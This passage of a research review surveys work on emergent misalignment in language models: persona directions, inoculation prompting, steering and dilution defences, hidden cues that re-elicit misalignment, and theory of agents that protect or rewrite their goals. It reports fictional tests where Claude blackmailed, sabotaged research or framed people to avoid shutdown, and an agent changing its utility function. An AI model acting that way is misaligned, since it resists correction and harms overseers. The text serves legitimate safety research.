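| Add the persona to the model that was never fine-tuned | Up to 45.4%, compared with 0.0% | No misalignment |
| Remove the persona from activations after fine-tuning | About 36% fewer | Almost no change |

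Nadaf chose the subspace before running these experiments, so they are stronger evidence than experiments on a direction found by examining a model that is already misaligned. The persona can cause misalignment by itself, and misalignment didn't form without it. Removing the persona after training had a smaller effect, which suggests that by then the model may also produce harmful answers in other ways, though the removal may just work less well at that stage.

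Intervening on the weights, by contrast, had almost no effect. When Nadaf blocked the weight updates from moving along the persona directions, the model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the block. Nadaf's explanation is that the weight changes that produce the persona lie mostly in other directions. A change to a weight matrix early in the network can alter the persona in later layers without lying along the persona directions.

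Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the disposition out of the weights after training:

- The first tried to separate the harmful disposition from the ability to portray a harmful author, and to remove only the disposition. The ability fell by more than the disposition did.
- The second subtracted the persona's share of the weight change made in fine-tuning. This share was only 0.3% of the total, and subtracting it didn't reduce the misalignment.
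- The third removed the persona directions from the matrices that write into the activations. The harmful behaviour came back when Nadaf injected the persona at the same strength that had been enough before the edit. About 97% of the persona, extracted again from the edited model, lay in the space that the edit had cleared.

All three edits translated directions in the activations into directions in the weights the same way, so a better translation might work. Nadaf also judged the edits by the probabilities the model gave to prepared answers, without having it write new ones.

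### What the persona experiments leave open

These results all come from one model, but the most important limit is that removing the persona during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour. The model's score for learning to give bad advice in the field it was trained on fell from 0.90 to zero. That score depends on the same harm ratings as the main result, so it had to fall once the answers became harmless. But removing the persona may have prevented the model from representing a bad character at all, and Nadaf didn't test the model's general abilities afterwards.

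The persona subspace also overlaps with a direction associated with the model's role as an assistant. Nadaf repeated the removal but left the overlapping part in place, and again found no misalignment, so damage to the assistant role probably doesn't explain the result.

The experiments show that misalignment depends on the persona, but not why training strengthens that persona. Nadaf favours author inference and tested it by comparing the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' experiment with the same code presented as teaching material. The first training step on the original version pushed the model about 7% further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version. The code was identical, so its apparent purpose must have caused the difference.

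But a first training step on ordinary, harmless conversation moved the model even further, and the difference in purpose didn't persist in the finished models. Those trained on the insecure version gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. This is the reverse of what author inference predicts and of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

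Author inference also implies that bad advice in several fields is stronger evidence of a bad author than the same amount in one field. When Nadaf kept the amount of text fixed and spread it over all four fields, misaligned answers became more probable than when the weight changes from four separate runs were merged. But in the answers the model actually wrote, the misalignment rate of 26.9% was not reliably higher than the single-field average of 15.4%.

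### Single features and shared attention heads

Evidence from other models supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already present. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. People can often name what activates a feature, such as sarcasm or a request to ignore the rules.

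The researchers fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful advice and, for comparison, on good advice. In each model, they looked for features that were more active after the harmful training and chose 25 to 39 with descriptions that seemed relevant. They then steered the well-behaved models towards each chosen feature, and about a fifth of these features caused misalignment. The table compares the strongest feature in each model with fine-tuning on three harmful datasets.

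| Model | Misaligned answers with one feature steered | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

Steering could also reduce misalignment. In a Llama model given harmful medical training, strengthening a feature connected with the assistant's role cut the rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. Steering with randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to cause it.

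However, the features produced different villains. On the same prompt, one Gemma 2 feature led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to rigid rules about gender, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation. These differences are hard to explain if the model has a single switch between a good character and an evil one.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated such features, to see where the features might come from. They found many stories about villains and domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these pages mostly made the models incoherent, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material made up to 10.8% of the models' responses misaligned. The question-and-answer format may matter more than who wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with human-written chemistry answers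 from an online forum. The answers that users had rated highest also produced it, to a lesser extent.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads by how much each one moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the original output of each model's top five heads reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports advice. Random heads from the same layers had little effect. The rates come from only nine prompts, but the results suggest that fine-tuning on different narrow topics changes some of the same parts of the model. Author inference and shared weights would each lead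 to this result.

### Similar prompts change most

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger argument for shared weights. The researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After harmful fine-tuning, the closest prompts drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations use scores averaged over up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

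Edits to facts spread in a similar way, since a ROME edit has the largest effect on keys that overlap with the edited one.

Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. The test questions are closer in form to requests for advice, so this difference is easier to explain by shared weights than by a judgement about the author of the training data.

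Li and colleagues also found that directions for misalignment don't always transfer between models trained on different data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. These results are compatible with Nadaf's, whose three fine-tuned models closely resembled one another, because all three were trained on bad advice.

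The researchers also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona. When they told models to be evil, distance from the training data didn't predict harm on average, but results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation between distance and harm was −0.66 with an evil prompt and −0.65 after harmful fine-tuning, while in Gemma the evil prompt reversed the pattern. This evidence counts against a persona that takes over equally in every situation, but it doesn't rule out one that becomes active mainly when a prompt resembles the training data.

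### Is the broad solution easier?

Drake and Eberstadt tested the easier-solution account by varying how freely training could change the model. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can use.

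Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA training on insecure code, but only 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt interpret this to mean that a very restricted change can't build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens the model's existing harmful persona, which fits the examples fairly well. In their view, a less restricted change could build the separate mechanism.

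However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still caused about 22% misalignment, so being free to change every weight isn't enough to keep the effect narrow. The researchers suggest that medical advice already lies close to broadly harmful behaviour inside the model, but they reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others, such as how openly harmful the data were. The effect of rank didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model, where misalignment was rare at every rank.

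Zhang and colleagues tried a different way to find a narrow solution, training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They hoped that some runs would learn the advice just as well but stay better aligned elsewhere. None did so by a meaningful margin. On their larger sets of questions, no run scored more than about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run that had learned the advice less well. This fits the claim that narrow solutions are hard to find, but the researchers tried only one search method.

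Nadaf found that the loss, as a function of the model's weights, curved about seven times as sharply along the persona directions as along random ones. This rules out the version of the idea in which training changes the persona directions so readily because the model can move along them without raising the loss.

### Do the model's characters break down?

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. They had four models, including GPT-4o, answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every question ten times in every role.

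GPT-4o's answers became more extreme after training on insecure code. It chose one end of the 0–5 scale 19% of the time before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less consistent: a measure of their stability within a role fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of the loss of consistency comes from fine-tuning in general.

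General incompetence doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the models lost no detectable accuracy on a knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors on a simple task that required the same kind of numerical answer. The ratings also differed from those the original models gave when playing a toxic character. In that role, the original models rated care and fairness low, while most of the insecure-code models rated nearly everything high.

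Costa and Vicente also measured how many independent directions one model's activations used to represent 1,000 roles. After training on insecure code, the number at the last layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model. This change was about 7 percentage points larger than the change after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the two changes differed by only half a percentage point.

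"Collapse" may be too strong a word. After harmful training, the average ratings of different characters moved further apart because the answers became more extreme. If the characters had merged, their ratings should have become more similar. The study also lacks an experiment like Nadaf's, in which changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour. The loss of nuance could be a consequence of misalignment or a separate effect of the same training.

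### Can dispositions be edited one at a time?

The evidence best supports a combination of explanations. Models can represent harmful characters before any harmful training, and strengthening such a character often fits the training examples more easily than learning a narrow exception. How far the change spreads depends on how similar other situations are to those examples. It is much less certain whether the model also infers something about the intentions of whoever wrote them.

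If this is right, a model's dispositions aren't separate, and a developer can't replace them one at a time. In Nadaf's experiment, the broad misalignment and the narrow bad advice disappeared together. Full fine-tuning on insecure code is the best counterexample because it left other behaviour almost unchanged, but the model also hardly learned to write insecure code, scoring about 10% on Drake and Eberstadt's test for it.

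A disposition is not necessarily a separate part of a model just because a single feature can strengthen it. In Vetter and colleagues' tests, the features that caused the most misalignment were often not the ones that could correct it. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its harmful persona while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, apparently because the training compensated for the steering.

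Dispositions seem to share some of the model's machinery, but not all of it. Bad dispositions are not all one general badness, since different data produce different directions and different kinds of harm. A developer who changes one disposition should therefore expect related ones to change too, but can't tell which from the edited behaviour alone.

All these experiments trained models to behave harmfully, so they don't establish that good values work the same way. Arora and colleagues found that training in one value brought out related ones, as we would expect if those values shared machinery. But nobody has yet removed or injected a subspace for a value such as honesty and checked how this affects fairness or tact.

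## Can developers limit or direct what else changes?

When training a model on one thing also changes others, a developer can try to limit the change or direct where it spreads. Limiting it makes sense when the training data contain something bad, and researchers have mostly tested this on emergent misalignment. Directing it makes more sense for values, which developers usually want a model to apply widely.

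### Dilution, correction and inoculation

Developers can't always remove bad examples from training data. They may not know which ones are bad, or the bad examples may also teach something useful, for example when well-documented code contains a security flaw.

Dilution mixes the bad examples with many harmless ones. A model that behaved badly everywhere would fit most of this data poorly, so training should favour one that behaves well in general. Corrective fine-tuning also uses harmless examples, but trains the model on them after the bad ones, to restore its original behaviour.

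Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but trains on them with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, for instance by telling the model that it is a malicious, evil assistant. The model can then fit the examples by following an instruction, so there is less pressure on it to become malicious by default. The developer removes the prompt before people use the model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk parts of training for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

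### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods. They asked the models the eight open-ended questions from the original insecure code experiment, first on their own and then with a cue that resembled the training data.

In one test of dilution, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

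They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and in a separate test trained on the code first and then on the conversations. Here the cue was a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. The first row of the table comes from the original experiment, which used a slightly different coding cue.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, coding cue |
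|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Dilution almost eliminated misalignment on plain questions, but much of it remained when the cue was present, and cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly helped. Corrective fine-tuning worked much better, leaving a very low misalignment rate of 0.41%.

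However, correction may fail in situations that the good examples don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to reward hack. Safety training on conversations removed the models' misalignment in conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in tasks where the models acted through tools.

Inoculation also left some misalignment that appeared only under certain prompts. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, innocent-sounding system prompts, such as one describing the model as truth-seeking, made it give misaligned answers again. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

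The triggers were hard to predict. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 examples, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then inoculated ten models with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of them gave the name at most 1% of the time without the prompt, but close to 100% of the time with it. Some models gave the name even when a prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. When the researchers worded the inoculation prompt differently, only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

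These results also qualify one of the controls in the original insecure code experiment. In that control, the users in the training data asked for insecure code to teach a class. Training on this data had seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar classroom framing. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

Two variants of inoculation did better. The first trains a model on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. It no longer gave any under similar but harmless prompts. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

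The second variant includes the reasoning that led to each answer. This lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the exact prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. When the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the answers it had led to, the rate still fell to 6.3%, so most of the improvement must come from the answers themselves.

Anthropic's training has both features, which may help explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. But they measured misalignment without the inoculation prompt, so their result gives little evidence about how much misalignment a cue could still trigger.

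### Why some prompts bring the behaviour back

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what the triggers have in common. They inoculated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against five kinds of bad advice. The inoculated model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

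The researchers compared the model's activations just before it answered each of many other prompts with its average activations on the training examples. Prompts with activations more similar to that average produced more misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. When the unwanted behaviour was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text, so text similarity did not help predict the behaviour.

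This fits the earlier finding that harmful training changes a model's response to a prompt more when the model represents that prompt much like the training prompts. It also explains how a prompt can trigger the behaviour while asking for the opposite, since the model can represent opposite requests similarly. The evidence is only correlational, though, and comes from one family of models.

*Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), describes a way to make the triggers narrower. The researchers set aside 5% of the data as clean examples and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The clean examples appeared under varied, ordinary prompts, and all the others appeared under the inoculation prompt. In all six combinations of model and behaviour they tested, models trained this way showed the unwanted behaviour less often than models trained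 with ordinary inoculation when the prompt didn't ask for it. On average, they also kept more of the useful behaviour.

Bad examples mistaken for clean ones greatly increased unwanted behaviour, while inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. Inoculating is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

Users could still get the behaviour by asking for it. Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the English prompt with a new token. They first taught the model to associate the token with the bad behaviour, then used the token for inoculation and deleted it before release so that users could not enter it. With this method, Qwen3.6-27B trained on reckless sports advice gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time when a user typed the English prompt, compared with 32% with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues.

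But the behaviour is still in the model. An automated search using the weights found prompts that brought much of it back in two of the three models. The method also failed to contain sycophancy and harassment, and one model lost some of the useful behaviour.

### Supplying the bad trait from outside

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, calculate one for malice from two contrasting groups of answers, as with any other steering vector. They have the model answer the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a "helpful" one, and keep the questions on which both prompts had the intended effect.

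Subtracting the vector while people use the model can suppress the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the trait is malice, the vector already supplies the malice that would help the model fit the bad examples, so training is less likely to build it into the weights. Inoculation prompting uses a prompt to do much the same thing. But steering away from the harmful persona during training backfired for Drake and Eberstadt.

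Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first two columns of the table average their results over four datasets, covering insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defence lowers the first column but not the second, because the model should still learn what the examples teach about their own subject. The third column comes from a separate test that used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on mathematics. That model scored 66.3% before training.

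| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained field | Mathematics after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's predictions | 1.6% | 19.2% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| 5% extra harmless examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 91.3% |
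| 5% extra harmless examples, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | Not tested |

Preventative steering prevented the most misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning some of the narrow behaviour. Removing the persona subspace during training, as Nadaf did, had a similar drawback. In mathematics, steering left the model worse than before training. This may be because in reinforcement learning the model has to learn from its own attempts, and the vector distorts them. A weaker vector did no damage, but the model still learned nothing.

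The penalty can prevent a model from learning the intended change. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the operators in algebra problems, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the penalty, the model learned almost nothing, because the task required it to depart from its original predictions.

The best overall result came from a form of dilution. To choose the harmless examples, Kaczér and colleagues compared how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones predicted each answer:

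score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L is the loss, which is higher when a model assigns the answer a lower probability, and ε is a small number that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means the misaligned models assigned a low probability to a good answer, so training on it should work against misalignment. The researchers also left out refusals, which had made the model's replies less coherent.

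This result needs a further test because of what dilution did in the insecure code experiment. Kaczér and colleagues used general questions in three formats, which could miss misalignment that appears only in specific contexts, such as when a user mentions a contract.

### What preventative steering costs

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, applied the method to teaching facts. They trained a Qwen model on 1,000 events that happened after its training data ended. Given what the model had already learned, a new fact was much like an invented one, so the training also made the model more likely to make things up. Preventative steering with a hallucination vector brought hallucination back to its original level, and the model still answered 79% of questions about the new facts correctly, compared with 93% without steering. When they got the same reduction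 by steering the finished model instead, it answered 37% correctly. Preventative steering hardly affected scores on the MMLU knowledge test.

A stable MMLU score doesn't rule out other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, with and without preventative steering, and sent them harmful requests. With the strongest hallucination vector, compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 61% to 22% in Llama. All three models still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases, so the vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, its target.

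That side effect happened to be good, and it may largely have undone damage from the hallucination data, which seemed to weaken refusals by itself. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. The larger Qwen model's score didn't change on one safety benchmark and improved on a second, but its compliance with unsafe requests on a third rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. But a developer who checked only MMLU and the target trait would have missed all these changes.

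### Training on reasons

A developer can try to teach a lesson that has good effects when it spreads, instead of limiting how far it spreads. Kutasov and colleagues worked on a known problem with earlier versions of Claude, which in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to protect their goals or avoid being shut down.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the average rate of such actions only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers under a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed that prompt before training. The AI's actions in these examples were no better, but its answers explained its choices, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Nearly three times as much data of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

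Training on a much smaller dataset worked equally well, even though the dataset was far less like the test. In the dataset, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in the test the AI itself has to act. This training also improved results on a broad audit, which training on the test-like scenarios had not.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved other things besides the reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

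Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. None of these texts targeted blackmail, but together they lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that hadn't had the usual safety training. The benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but the researchers don't claim it would survive training that rewarded bad behaviour.

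Good behaviour can depend on context too. Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research in the fictional scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Even after the new training, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe. The training may have partly attached the values to a named character.

### The same examples, different values

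*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly documents can determine what a model learns from examples. A model spec describes how a developer wants a model to behave. The researchers trained models on generated documents about a spec during midtraining, a stage between initial training on general text and fine-tuning.

Researchers wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

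The conversations were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one the model learned. The documents had a weaker effect alone than when followed by the conversations.

The researchers found the same pattern in a more serious test, where an AI working as an email agent discovers that the company may replace it and has opportunities to cause harm. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 68% of the time before training, 5% after midtraining and fine-tuning, and 48% after fine-tuning alone, even when the fine-tuning examples included reasoning. Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 54% to 7% with both kinds of training and to 14% with fine-tuning alone. But fine-tuning on many more examples with reasoning made Qwen3-32B do as well without the midtraining documents, so their advantage may not last in models that receive a lot of such fine-tuning.

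In a more controlled test of whether reasons matter, the researchers extended a five-rule spec with either explanations or an equal length of more detailed rules. Both versions reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop the models from twisting their own rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this kind of reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. Explanations therefore help, but part of their benefit comes from the added detail.

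### When the documents don't work

Other companies have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. Both then went through reasoning training. On questions close to the documents, the first model did better, as expected. On more realistic conversations the difference mostly disappeared, and on agentic tasks neither model differed clearly from one trained without such documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the second model did better.

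OpenAI's set-up differed from Anthropic's in two ways that may matter. The documents described AIs choosing good or bad actions in fictional scenarios and did not teach a particular model's principles. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so no examples of good behaviour followed them. In the email-agent test, too, documents alone had a much smaller effect than documents and examples together.

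Google DeepMind had more success with Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports that training the model on example conversations improved its behaviour on all four safety tests, which differed from the training data in format or subject. Training on synthetic documents improved behaviour on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's abilities.

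The team's own training also had side effects. To teach the model good judgement about when to act, the team generated conversations in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask in every situation. Some versions also became worse at using tools, because the examples contained none. This could look like an improvement in safety, since a model has to be able to use a tool in order to misuse it.

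### Predicting side effects from the data

The Google DeepMind team now uses a language model to search batches of training examples for recurring patterns and count how common each one is. The search found examples that began by validating the user's emotions. When the researchers removed them, the share of the model's answers that began this way fell from 26% to 20%. They had also expected the removal to make the model less likely to confirm a user's delusions, but it made little difference. Finding the pattern in advance didn't enable them to predict its effect on other behavior.

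*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) makes a more ambitious attempt to predict how a dataset will change a model's values. The researchers ranked 265 values by how often the model favoured them in its answers to nearly 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other. They then took the model's activations for the answers in the training data and subtracted its activations for the answers it would have given without the training. If the difference pointed along the direction for a value such as playfulness, they predicted that playfulness would rise in the ranking. For preference training, they used the difference between the preferred and rejected answers instead.

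The predictions were usually better than chance, and using 1% of a dataset worked about as well as using all of it. When the data were narrow, predictions based on the model's activations were better than those based on the text. For example, training on buggy code lowered some safety-related values. The model's activations partly predicted this, but a method that compared only the meaning of the texts did not.

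But many of the values rise and fall together, depending on how readily the model refuses requests. Some of the method's apparent success may therefore come from predicting just the change in refusals. The method also predicts only which values will rise relative to others, not by how much, so it wouldn't have shown that a model was about to become openly misaligned.

Predictions based on the training data can also get the direction of a change wrong. In one preference dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, which suggested that training would make the model safer. Instead, the model became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than the ones it already gave. The effect of a dataset therefore depends on the model being trained, and a developer can't judge it from the data alone. The researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive.

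### Confine or direct?

For values, directing how a change spreads looks more promising than confining it. Training on principles has improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the training data. The confining methods that removed the most misalignment often blocked useful learning or left bad behaviour that a cue could still trigger. However, most of the strong results for directing come from Anthropic and its research fellows, and the tests rarely include cues designed to expose bad behaviour remaining from earlier training.

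The two approaches also fail differently. When confinement fails, a model can pass ordinary tests and still behave badly in certain contexts. If developers try to direct the change and fail, the wrong lesson can spread as widely as the right one would have. In the cheese experiment, nobody could have told from the conversations which value the model would learn. An ambiguity or mistake in a company's principles could likewise affect behaviour in areas the company never considered.

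Developers will probably need both to teach good principles and to limit the effects of bad examples, since teaching principles doesn't remove bad examples from the rest of the training. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two approaches in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs may behave badly in a special "quarantine" mode but behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt placing it in that mode. Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. On broader tests, misalignment fell from 41% to 17%.

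Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. In this experiment, explaining the boundary to the model was not enough to contain the misalignment. Prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning still increased it, even when they didn't mention the quarantine mode, and the benefit didn't carry over reliably to smaller and larger models of the same family.

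## Does wanting to keep its goals let an agent modify itself safely?

A system that edits itself would have to judge the result by its own goals rather than a developer's. According to an argument from the 2000s, this would make it careful. If a capable agent stops caring about its goals, it will also stop working towards them, so it has a reason not to change them.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

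Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves and to protect their goals from change, unless their designers counteract this. A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the reasoning. Improving its own software helps an agent with everything it does afterwards, but a subtle change to its goals would affect all of that too. If a malicious program gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would work against what it used to want. Omohundro therefore expected agents to study themselves closely and to deliberate before changing themselves.

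Omohundro also expected agents to turn vague goals into an explicit utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent with inconsistent goals can waste its resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it can keep traveling in circles without ever being better off. A self-improving agent would look for such faults in itself and remove them.

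An agent that wants to keep its goals may still have reason to change them. It might have an odd utility function that refers to its own stored form, or one that takes up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. More plausibly, the best way to serve its current goals might be to give itself a real desire for revenge and let potential attackers see it, so that they are deterred.

### Changing only what it can prove

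Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that makes a change only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its utility function and what it knows about its environment. It can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but first it must prove that

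utility of making this rewrite now > utility of keeping the present code and searching on

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so it doesn't simply accept the first improvement it finds. It can even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove the replacement is better according to the old one.

Because of this caution, the machine must pass up any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system that includes arithmetic has true statements that can't be proved within it, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Schmidhuber adds that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic version could prove only that a change is probably good.

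Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a related result without requiring the agent to search for proofs. At each step, Hibbard's agent chooses both an action and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will follow next. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility and changes policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard showed that this agent never changes its policy. For another policy to be worth more, it would at some point have to make a more valuable choice than the agent's own policy would, but the agent's own policy always makes the most valuable choice available.

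Hibbard focused mainly on agents that calculate utility from a learned model of the world instead of directly from their observations. Such agents have less reason to fool their own sensors. The proposition also covers other agents, but it assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. Hibbard warns that a real agent may make a mistake or fail to stop others from corrupting it.

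### Three ways to value a change

Whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it calculates the value of changing them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies two kinds of change. In policy modification, an action also sets the policy the agent will follow next. In utility modification, an action also sets the agent's next utility function, which in turn changes its policy.

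They compared three kinds of agent, using the example of a chess player that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the top score of 1 whatever happens. Suppose it wins 80% of its games now but would win only 10% after the change, because winning would no longer affect its score. Suppose also that each game counts for 90% as much as the one before. A future in which every game scores 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

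| Agent | Whose choices it predicts | Which goal it scores them by | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its present or its changed self | The changed goal | 8 | 10 |
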